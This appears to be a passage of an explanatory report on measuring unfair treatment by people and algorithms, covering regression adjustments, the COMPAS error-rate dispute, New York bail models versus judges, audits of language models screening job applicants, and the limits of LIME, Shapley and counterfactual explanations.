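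A regulator acting on an estimate of 72% would still accuse many innocent employers. Kline and Walters calculated that with ten applications per job, a regulator could catch 7% to 10% of the jobs where employers discriminate and wrongly flag fewer than 0.2% of the rest. If employers discriminate in 170 of 1,000 jobs, the regulator would catch between 12 and 17 of them, wrongly flag one or two others, and miss more than 150.

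Paired tests can also mislead if employers think one group varies more than another. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2010) discusses this criticism, which Heckman and Siegelman raised in 1993. For example, an employer might expect men and women with the same résumé to be equally good on average, but think men vary more around that average. If the résumé falls well short of what the job needs, the employer will think the man is more likely to be good enough and call him. If the résumé far exceeds what the job needs, the employer will think the man is more likely to fall short and prefer the woman. The employer treats the sexes differently in both cases, but a tester who sent only weak résumés would wrongly conclude that the employer always favors men.

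### Adjusting for everything on file

A paired test would have cleared Duke Power, because the company turned away Black and white workers without diplomas alike. An analyst with the company's records could instead compare all its decisions using regression, a method that estimates the gap between groups after adjusting for other recorded factors. For loans, it might look like this:

chance of approval = a + (b × income) + (c × credit score) + … + (g × group)

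The weight *g* is the gap that remains between applicants whose other recorded facts are the same. It will be wrong if lenders used relevant information that the analyst doesn't have. For example, if lenders consider late payments, and these are more common in one group but missing from the data, the regression can suggest discrimination where there was none. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

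Analysts usually respond by adding more factors, but this can create the opposite error. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black men apply to Duke Power, and 34 of the white men and 12 of the Black men have finished high school, the percentages in the 1960 census. The company hires everyone with a diploma and nobody without one, so it takes 34 white men and 12 Black men. White and Black men with the same diploma status are hired at the same rate, so a regression that adjusts for the diploma will put the effect of race at zero, even though the Supreme Court found the diploma rule itself unlawful.

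The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this problem included-variable bias. It can also conceal deliberate discrimination. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who adjusted for neighbourhood would find no racial gap, because lenders were using neighbourhood to discriminate.

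The economist Gary Becker proposed another approach, examining how the decisions turned out. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers do, the lender may have held them to a higher standard. But this test can wrongly suggest a higher standard even when a lender applies one rule to everyone. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to anyone at least 90% likely to repay. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants either 99% or 50%. The bank's Black borrowers will repay 99% of the time and its white borrowers 95%, although everyone faced the same cut-off.

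### Adjusting only for risk

In their 2026 paper on disparate impact, Jung and colleagues propose adjusting only for the risk or benefit that the decision is supposed to depend on. They tried this method, called risk-adjusted regression, on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers who believed that a person had a weapon could frisk them by patting down their outer clothing. Frisks suit the method because they have a clear aim and the officers recorded whether they found a weapon, which they did in only 1.7% of frisks.

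The first step is to estimate each person's risk:

R = chance of carrying a weapon, given what the officer recorded before deciding

The researchers trained a model on about a million stops from 2008 and 2009. They could use only the people whom officers had frisked, since nobody knows what the others were carrying (the selective-labels problem). They deliberately kept race and its possible proxies among the inputs, because leaving out a useful input can distort the estimate, while including one that doesn't help to predict weapons has little effect. For example, Jung and colleagues point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model of reoffending that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

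For the second step, they applied this model to 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011, and fitted a short equation to the officers' decisions:

chance of a frisk = β(group) + β(risk) × R

The difference between β for Black pedestrians and β for white pedestrians is the gap between the two groups among people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The researchers compared Hispanic and white pedestrians in the same way.

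| Adjustment | How much more often officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white ones |
|---|---|
| None | 13 to 14 percentage points |
| All recorded factors | 3 to 4 points |
| Estimated risk only | About 15 points |

The conventional regression showed a small racial gap in frisk rates because it adjusted for factors like "furtive movements" as if they were legitimate reasons to frisk. Such factors predicted weapons poorly, and officers recorded them more often for some races. Adjusting for the risk of carrying a weapon made the gap slightly larger than the raw one, because the white people police stopped were more likely to have a weapon but less likely to be frisked. Officers barely responded to risk at all, and frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time.

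In the 2018 version of the paper, Jung and colleagues checked the risk-adjusted method by simulating ten million stops in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. Black pedestrians still had about 1.6 times the odds of being frisked as white pedestrians at equal risk. The conventional regression showed almost no gap, which was correct about disparate treatment but missed the disparate impact. The risk-adjusted estimate was close to the true figure.

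Real risk estimates contain errors, so the third step is to work out how large the errors would have to be to overturn the result. The researchers assumed an average size for the errors, then calculated the smallest gap consistent with it. To choose a plausible size, they deleted the 20 items on the police form that described the circumstances of the stop and estimated everyone's risk again. The estimates changed by 0.7 percentage points on average, which is 44% of the overall rate of finding weapons. Even with errors that large, the gap would be more than 7.5 percentage points for both groups.

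This is strong evidence about frisks, but other decisions are harder to test this way because the method needs an outcome that measures what the decision was for. Finding a weapon is a fairly clear outcome, but an employer with only promotion records would be adjusting for its managers' opinions. Jung and colleagues also say that the third step can't replace detailed records, and that for some decisions, such as college admissions, it isn't clear what the outcome should be.

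The New York analysis also includes only people whom officers had already stopped. If police stopped Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, that would help explain why fewer of them had weapons, but a study of frisks can't measure the harm from the stops themselves.

A single average can hide differences within groups. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true for high-risk people. Which group was treated worse overall therefore depends on how an analyst averages over levels of risk, and Jung and colleagues know of no court that has settled how to do that.

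### The COMPAS dispute

A simpler way to check a model is to count its mistakes in each group. In 2016, such a count started the best-known dispute about a risk score. COMPAS, sold by the company Northpointe, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the news organisation used a public records request to get scores for 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica kept only the people scored before trial and checked whether police arrested them for a new offence within two years. It counted scores of 5 or more as "higher risk".

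| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 1,901 | 966 |
| … but rated low risk | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Not arrested again | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| … but rated higher risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| … and arrested again | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

COMPAS's false-alarm rate, the share of people without a new arrest whom it had rated higher risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants (45%) as for white defendants (23%). Its miss rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom it had rated low risk, was higher for white defendants (48%) than for Black defendants (28%).

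Northpointe replied that the score was unbiased because a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both races. In each group, roughly 60% of those who received one were arrested again, a share called the score's precision. The company argued that false-alarm rates were of no practical use to a judge, who has to decide before knowing who will reoffend. ProPublica answered that defendants see this differently. Someone who will not reoffend has reason to care how often the score wrongly flags people like him.

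The two measures are easy to confuse. In that answer, ProPublica wrote that 45% of Black defendants with higher-risk ratings had been misclassified. The correct figure is 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants. The 45% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who had received higher-risk ratings.

ProPublica's data also contained a processing error that inflated the two-year rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting the error changes the score's precision but has little effect on the false-alarm and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

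### Why the measures conflict

If two groups have different rates of new arrests, a score that is equally precise for both can't also have the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate for both (Chouldechova, 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*). This is why Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about their numbers.

Let *p* be the share of a group that police arrest again, known as its base rate. Write FPR for the false-alarm rate, FNR for the miss rate and PPV for precision. In a group of N people:

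- The score correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N people.
- A share PPV of all flags are correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false alarms.
- The people without a new arrest number (1 − p) × N.

Multiplying the first quantity by the number of false alarms per correct flag gives the total of false alarms. Dividing that total by the number of people without a new arrest gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

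If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the false-alarm rates have to differ. Suppose a score has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms | 150 | 90 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
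| False-alarm rate | 30% | 12.9% |

A court could lower the first group's false-alarm rate to 12.9% while keeping the precision at 0.7, but the score would then miss 70% of the people in that group who are later arrested again. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that the conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or the score never raises a false alarm. These exceptions are of little practical help. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result.

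In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If COMPAS's overall precision and miss rate applied to both groups, the formula would give false-alarm rates of about 42% and 26%. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so by this estimate the difference in base rates accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in false-alarm rates.

The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a rule that adds six months to the sentence of everyone the score rates as higher risk. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about 1.3 months longer on average than white defendants, even if the score were equally precise for both groups.

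The base rates are also open to question because they count arrests, not crimes. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* (2022) points out that Black and white Americans use drugs at similar rates, but police arrest them for drug crimes at very different rates. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on new arrests, so their figures can't correct for that.

### What secrecy prevented

ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher-risk rating. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that this result is unreliable because outsiders didn't know how COMPAS used age.

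The company's documentation describes a formula in which each extra year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. To check this, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age, which usually belonged to people with no earlier record. If the documentation were right, these scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, each year lowered the underlying score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

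Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger, so a regression that handles age badly can attribute part of age's effect to race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the COMPAS scores, adding race barely improved their predictions of the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race once they had taken age and criminal history into account.

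Rudin and colleagues' criticism that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age isn't entirely accurate. ProPublica's published regression sorted defendants into three age bands, which causes a similar problem because it treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age. Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction of COMPAS also lacked the 12 answers about work and education and the 10 about drug use that the tool uses. They call their conclusion a hypothesis because only Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could check it. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe gave ProPublica the outline of its formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

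Outsiders could establish that COMPAS had unequal error rates without seeing its formula, but they could not tell how much race or its proxies contributed to the gap. Publishing the formula would have shown this, but it would not have settled whether the error rates were unfair, since a transparent model can produce the same gap. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

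### What decisions alone leave open

**The cause.** Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, divide the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups into three parts:

gap = difference in base rates + difference in measurement error + difference in estimation error

In the earlier example, the model gave one group a 30% chance of promotion and the other 20%, and the whole gap was measurement error. Estimation error or a difference in base rates could have led to the same decisions, but the remedies are different. Better training data can reduce estimation error, and a better label can reduce measurement error, while a difference in base rates comes from outside the model.

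The Office of Legal Counsel's stricter rule on causation would also make the cause matter more in American courts. Federal agencies are retreating from claims based on effects alone. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks et al., 2026) cites an executive order by President Trump that condemns disparate-impact liability and directs agencies away from enforcing it.

Comparing decisions across groups can reveal unfairness only for the attributes someone tests. Most of the argument over COMPAS was about race, but ProPublica also compared men and women. Of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who assumed the rating meant the same for both would have overestimated the women's risk, and no comparison by race would have revealed the error. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward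 County didn't use it. Testing every attribute, however, can produce false alarms. At the usual 5% significance threshold, an analyst who checks 20 attributes that make no difference should expect about one.

The choice of files also limits what a test can detect. If the warehouse company tests its model by swapping names only on files without employment gaps, it will not learn how the model treats women who took time off to raise children.

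Unfairness to a small group is hard to establish from decisions alone. If the two members received different decisions in only five pairs of a paired test, all five would favor the same group by chance one time in 16, so even that result would not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. ProPublica's regression estimated an effect for Native American defendants almost three times as large as the one for Black defendants, but there were so few Native American defendants that the data were also compatible with no effect.

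Kline and Walters note that courts usually want to know whether a particular person suffered discrimination, whereas their method estimates whether an employer treats groups differently in general. An employer can do so without having discriminated against a particular applicant. Suppose a company passes 50% of files with a man's name and 46% of the same files with a woman's name, and a woman's name never turns a fail into a pass. Of every 100 women, 54 fail, and 4 of those would have passed with a man's name. The company certainly discriminates, but there is a 93% chance that any given rejected woman would have failed anyway.

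An investigator with access to a model that always gives the same file the same score can learn more than the decisions alone reveal by changing one fact in a file and running it again. Glenn Rodríguez needed a similar test after a parole board turned him down. Rudin and colleagues report that his COMPAS form contained a wrong answer, which he noticed only after the decision. He could point to the mistake but couldn't get the decision changed, because he had no way to show what his score would have been without it.

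## Who treats groups more unequally on the same task, people or models?

ProPublica showed that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants, but it didn't show whether Broward County's judges would have treated the two groups more equally without COMPAS. To find that out, researchers have to apply the same measure to people and models doing the same task. They have come closest with bail decisions in New York City, and have made rougher comparisons in hiring.

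### Predicting who will miss court

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants whom New York judges had released or jailed before trial between 2008 and 2013. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers trained a model to predict missed hearings. The model added up the results of many small decision trees and used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex.

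Judges released about 74% of defendants, including almost half of the 1% whom the model rated riskiest. Of the defendants released from that 1%, 56% then missed a hearing.

The judges might have been lenient on purpose, and nobody knows how the people they jailed would have behaved. The researchers got round both problems by using the fact that the city largely assigns cases to whichever judge is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They started with the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and asked which of them a stricter judge should have jailed. Stricter judges jailed an extra 13% of all defendants compared with the most lenient fifth, and reduced missed hearings by 18.7%. Jailing people starting with those the model rated riskiest would have achieved the same reduction with an extra 6.3%.

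The researchers also simulated a court that followed the model in every case. They had to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar files. If the court jailed as many people as the judges had, missed hearings would fall by 24.7%. If it allowed as many missed hearings as the judges had, the share of defendants in jail would fall from 26.4% to 15.4%.

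These guesses could be too optimistic if judges had noticed warning signs missing from the file, such as a gang tattoo. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested the extreme assumption that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. Under that assumption, the model kept 58% of its reduction in missed hearings and 44% of its reduction in jailing. The simulation also assumes judges always follow the model, but real judges often override a score.

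Logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each input a fixed weight, also outperformed the judges, though the gains from the decision trees were about 25% larger.

The model's better predictions did not by themselves make the treatment of racial groups more equal. Black and Hispanic people were about 82% of defendants, 88.9% of those the judges jailed, and 90.1% of those the model would have jailed if it had released the same share of defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues consider the difference between the last two figures very small, given the size of their test sample.

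The model reduced both the share of minorities in jail and the number of missed hearings only with an added constraint. One version ranked defendants separately within each racial group and jailed no more Black defendants and no more Hispanic defendants than the judges had. It kept almost all of the reduction in missed hearings. Tighter limits brought the minority share below the judges' and still led to fewer missed hearings than the judges' decisions did. To apply any of these limits, though, a court would have to consider each defendant's race, which could count as disparate treatment.

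### What judges add to the file

Judges see and hear the defendant, so they might predict better than a model that has only the file. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions. This "predicted judge" reproduced what judges usually did with a given kind of file and left out whatever else had swayed them on the day. If the defendant's manner in court was useful evidence, the real judges should have done better than the predicted judge.

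Judges did worse than a model trained to imitate their decisions. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed an additional 6.6% of all defendants compared with the most lenient fifth, and reduced missed hearings by 9.9%. Following the model would have achieved the same reduction by jailing an additional 4.7%. To test whether the model did well simply because it averaged out individual judges' mistakes, the researchers also built models of single judges, which outperformed the real judges too. They concluded that judges were responding to noise as if it were information.

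Some apparent mistakes might reflect a judge's values, for example if she jails few people because she thinks jail does great harm. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, derived a test that allows for this. It looks for decisions that don't fit accurate predictions, even assuming that a judge may be as strict or lenient as she likes and may know things that aren't in the file. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) describes its use on the New York data.

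Suppose a judge releases a group of older defendants, 40% of whom miss court. She also jails a group of younger defendants, at most 20% of whom would have missed court, judging by similar people whom other judges released. If she minds a missed hearing equally in both groups, no level of strictness can explain both decisions. In the published version (2024), Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share could be higher, because the test catches only mistakes that neither this kind of strictness nor private knowledge could explain. But the test detects poor predictions, which a judge can make without treating racial groups unequally.

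### Release rates at equal risk

The racial make-up of a jail doesn't show whether a court treats similar people alike. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, compared white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. By misconduct they mean missing court or being arrested for a new offence. With *r* as the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, their measure is

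gap = (1 − r) × (gap in release rates among people who would not commit misconduct) + r × (gap among people who would)

Nobody can tell which of these groups a jailed defendant belongs to, but because judges are assigned at random, the researchers could estimate how many defendants belong to each. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants of each race would show the average risk for that race. No judge does, so the researchers extrapolated from lenient ones. In an invented example, judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of Black defendants see misconduct by 34%, 36% and 38% of those they release. Extending that line to a 100% release rate gives an average risk of 40%.

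Because judges get similar cases, that average applies to each judge's caseload. Suppose one judge hears 100 Black and 100 white defendants, with average risks of 40% and 30%:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 70 | 78 |
| … of whom commit misconduct | 21 | 18 |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 40 | 30 |
| Share of these released | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
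| Would not commit misconduct | 60 | 70 |
| Share of these released | 49 of 60 (81.7%) | 60 of 70 (85.7%) |

The raw gap in release rates is 8 points. The gap is 7.5 points among people who would commit misconduct and 4 points among those who wouldn't. With an overall misconduct risk of 35%, the weighted average of these two gaps is about 5.3 points. The remaining 2.7 points reflect the difference in average risk between the groups.

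In the real data, the raw gap was 6.8 points. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of it, or 62%, remained when comparing people who would have behaved the same way. At least 87% of judges had some gap, and stricter judges tended to have larger ones. A further analysis attributed the gap partly to racial bias and partly to statistical discrimination, in which a judge predicts accurately but treats people differently because of differences between their groups.

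In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), the same economists applied this measure to a model much like the one Kleinberg and colleagues had built. They trained their model on New York defendants without race, ethnicity or sex, and set its cut-off so that it would release as many people as the judges did.

| | Judges | Race-blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall release rate | 73% | 73% |
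| Raw gap between white and Black defendants | 6.8 points | 10.4 points |
| Gap at equal risk | 4.2 points | 7.9 points |
| Share of the raw gap | 62% | 76% |

On this measure, the model treated Black and white defendants nearly twice as unequally as the judges did. A simpler regression model had a gap of 6.7 points, so the first model's complexity was not the main reason.

Most of the model's gap came from defendants who would miss court or be arrested if released. By Arnold and colleagues' estimates, the model would release about 65% of these defendants if they were white but only 49% if they were Black. Among defendants who would do neither, it would release about 85% of white and 83% of Black defendants, a difference that could be due to chance. The model therefore treated the groups unequally mainly by mistakenly releasing a larger share of white defendants, rather than by jailing many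 more harmless Black defendants than harmless white ones.

Noise may also have made the judges' treatment of the two racial groups look more equal. A judge who decided every case by tossing a coin would have no racial gap, but would jail people for no reason. If New York's judges respond to irrelevant details, as Kleinberg and colleagues found, some of their decisions are close to random, which would tend to bring the two groups' release rates closer together. A more consistent model loses this effect.

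The comparison also depends on the release rate. The model's gap narrowed as the release rate rose, so a court that used better predictions to release more people might end up with a smaller gap than one that used them to prevent missed hearings. Arnold and colleagues also acknowledge that, because misconduct includes new arrests, two people with equal risk on their measure may not be equally likely to commit a crime.

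The model's gap can be removed, at least on paper. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trace the gap in a simple model's scores to its inputs:

gap in scores = sum over all inputs of (difference in the input between equally risky Black and white defendants × the input's weight)

In New York, a conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than equally risky white defendants. Each input can contribute to such a gap. For example, if Black defendants have on average 0.4 more past convictions than equally risky white defendants, perhaps because of how police and prosecutors treated them, and each conviction adds 3 points to the score, then past convictions add 1.2 points to the gap. The researchers subtracted the average difference from each input for Black defendants and retrained the model. The gap disappeared,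 and the mean squared error fell by 12.1% because they had also corrected for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants.

Arnold and colleagues also simulated giving every judge a separate release quota for each race, which almost eliminated the judges' gap. The quotas and the corrected model both use race explicitly, and Arnold and colleagues describe the model's legal position as unclear.

### Names on job applications

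In hiring, researchers have run much the same paired test on employers and on language models. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 invented applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

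Companies differed widely around the average. The 20% of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, modelled their audit of 14 language models on this experiment. They took 6,006 real job advertisements, invented four pairs of candidates for each and varied only the name within a pair. Each model received an instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for the employers and for some of the models:

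| | White names minus Black names | Men's names minus women's names |
|---|---|---|
| 108 employers | +2.1 | About 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | −0.35 (could be chance) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names. Of the 13 models released since, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, though two of the nine results are weak after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

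Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap as larger than the employers', which they give as 1.6 percentage points. The published figure for employers is 2.1 points, about the same as the model's gap. The relative gaps differ because GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91% of applications, while employers turned away most applicants of either group. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10% of candidates with Black names and 8% of those with white names, so a Black name raised the chance of rejection by about a quarter. With employers, a Black name raised the chance of hearing nothing by only about 3%. Employers show the larger relative gap in success rates, since a white name raised the chance of a contact from them by about 9% and the chance of a yes from GPT-3.5-turbo by about 2%.

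The newer models' results are encouraging for Black applicants, but a preference for Black names is also unequal treatment. The results are limited evidence of how employers' systems behave. The models gave one-word answers about short, invented profiles, and the researchers switched off written reasoning for the models in the GPT-5 family. Many of the models were small or old versions. More realistic hiring prompts can bring bias back. The names came from lists in well-known discrimination studies, so newer models may have learned to recognise this kind of test. The audit included only one model from 2023, so it can't establish that models of that generation generally favoured white applicants.

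The field experiment measured decisions by software as well as by people, because large companies often screen applications with software. Kline and colleagues found that the racial gap was similar whichever outside firm ran a company's hiring website, and concluded that screening algorithms probably didn't explain the differences between companies. Companies that contacted applicants from a central office had much smaller gaps, which suggests that how a company organises its recruiters matters.

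### Real résumés

Hiding names prevents a model from reacting to them but doesn't guarantee similar results for each group. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, gave several language models about 10,000 pairings of real candidates with jobs from 2023 and 2024, with names and other personal details removed. They counted a candidate as passing if a model's score was at or above that model's median score, then divided the lowest pass rate of any racial group by the highest. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

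The ratios for the language models ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. GPT-4o passed 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of white candidates, 66% of Black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and its model did best, with a ratio of 0.96.

The vendor had an interest in the result, and the ratios don't show whether a model treated equally qualified people differently. Candidates from different groups may have applied for different jobs or had different experience. The measure of accuracy is also questionable, because the study counted candidates as "successful" if an employer had interviewed them, made them an offer or hired them. A model could therefore score well by matching biased recruiters' decisions. The researchers had those decisions but didn't compare the recruiters' pass rates by race with the models', so the study can't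 show whether the models treated groups more or less equally than the recruiters did.

The answer can also depend on what the employer asks the model. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the names or pronouns on 120 real, anonymous résumés. The models, most of them now several generations old, were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. But most models suggested lower pay for women, although the gap averaged less than three cents on the dollar. An employer that tested only the hiring decisions would have concluded that the models favoured women.

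### When many employers use the same model

An average gap doesn't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, she has about one chance in 3,000 of being rejected by all five. If all five use the same model with the same cut-off, and it always gives her file the same score, the chance is one in five, even though qualified applicants average one wrongful rejection each in both cases.

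Disagreement between people therefore offers some protection. Variation between judges is unfair to whoever draws a harsh one, but that person's next hearing may go better. Similarly, a Black applicant whom one of the worst companies ignores may do well elsewhere. The protection is incomplete because people share prejudices. Kline and colleagues couldn't rule out that all 108 companies favoured white names at least slightly.

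Gao and colleagues report that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's AI-powered screening software. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. If employers set their own criteria and cut-offs, an applicant who scores too low for one job may still pass the screening at another company. An applicant rejected 50 times can't tell whether 50 employers judged her separately or one model kept making the same mistake.

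## Do explanation methods reveal unfair treatment?

An applicant rejected by 50 employers could ask each of them to explain her score. Those that use opaque models would need a post-hoc explanation method to answer her. The best-known methods are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations, and all three can describe a model correctly without revealing that it disadvantages one racial group.

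### Three ways to explain one score

Suppose a company scores applicants with this formula:

score = 2 × years of experience − 3 × (1 if the applicant lives in postcode P, otherwise 0)

Applicants need 8 points for an interview. Race is not an input, but 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in P. The groups are the same size, and applicants average four years of experience regardless of group or address. One applicant from group A has five years of experience and lives in P, so she scores 7 and does not get an interview. The formula is short enough to understand without an explanation method, which makes it easy to check what each method reports.

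LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, such as one with six years of experience or one with a different address, and runs the model on each. It then gives each copy a weight according to how much it resembles the original:

weight = e^(−distance² ÷ σ²)

If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2 gets 0.02. Finally, LIME fits a simple formula to the model's scores on these copies, giving the closest copies the most weight and penalizing complexity. The company's model is already a simple formula, so LIME should recover it, with about 2 points for each year and −3 for the postcode. For a more complicated model, the result would hold only for files like hers. When the input is text, LIME can highlight the words that mattered most.

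Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. The share of input *j* is

φⱼ = sum over all sets S of the other inputs of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and *j*) − v(S)]

Here, *n* is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average score of people who match the applicant on everything in S. The fraction is the share of possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*. With two inputs there are two orders, each with a weight of one half.

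| What we know about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 |
| Five years of experience | 8.5 |
| Lives in P | 5 |
| Both | 7 |

Learning her experience raises the expected score by 2 points, and learning her postcode lowers it by 1.5 points, whichever we learn first. Her Shapley values are therefore +2 for experience and −1.5 for postcode. Adding them to the average score of 6.5 gives her score of 7.

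A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the file that would have changed the decision. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give a common version, which searches for the altered file that minimises

λ × (new score − desired score)² + distance from the original file

The number λ sets how much weight the method gives to reaching the desired score. The applicant would have passed with six more months of experience, or with an address outside P. The change the method reports depends on how its designer compares six months of work with moving house.

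### A disadvantage without an attribution

None of these explanations mentions race, because the model doesn't use it. But the postcode lowers scores by an average of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points in group A and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 points in group B, a difference of 1.8 points. Someone who knew where each group lived could guess this from the −3 for the postcode, but the applicant, who sees only her own explanation, might have no reason to suspect it.

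Adding race to the inputs being explained doesn't settle whether the model treats applicants unfairly. The formula above now assigns race part of the effect on the score, even though the model never receives it. Learning only that the applicant belongs to group A lowers her expected score by 0.9, because she probably lives in P. If we already know that she lives there, her race changes nothing. Race is assigned the average of these two effects, −0.45, and the postcode's share shrinks from −1.5 to −1.05. But according to Deck and colleagues, popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, don't account for correlations between inputs. A version of the formula that ignored them would assign race zero. An auditor who treated the number for race as a measure of discrimination would therefore get a different answer depending on the version.

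Comparing explanations across groups reveals more. Applicants in P need 5.5 years of experience to pass, while everyone else needs four. The average requirement is therefore 5.2 years for group A and 4.3 for group B. Popoola and Sheppard make this kind of comparison one of their requirements for fair explanations: acting on an explanation should not be harder for one group than for another.

### Seven claims about explanation and fairness

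Deck and colleagues sorted the claims in their 175 articles into seven types, and raised objections to each. The table gives a main objection for each type:

| Claim: explanations … | Objection |
|---|---|
| help to achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and a model that anyone can inspect may still be unfair |
| let people report whether a model meets a formal standard of fairness | A low weight on race doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, because of proxies and different base rates |
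| let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about what is unfair and what causes what |
| help people to reduce unfairness | Making a model ignore a protected attribute can hurt the group it was meant to help |
| help people to judge whether a model is fair | Explanations can mislead auditors and applicants, who often see only what the company selects |
| make people feel that a model is fair | People may feel this for poor reasons, such as having received the decision they wanted |
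| let people apply their own ideas of fairness to decisions | Common explanations don't give people the cues they need to know when to overrule a model |

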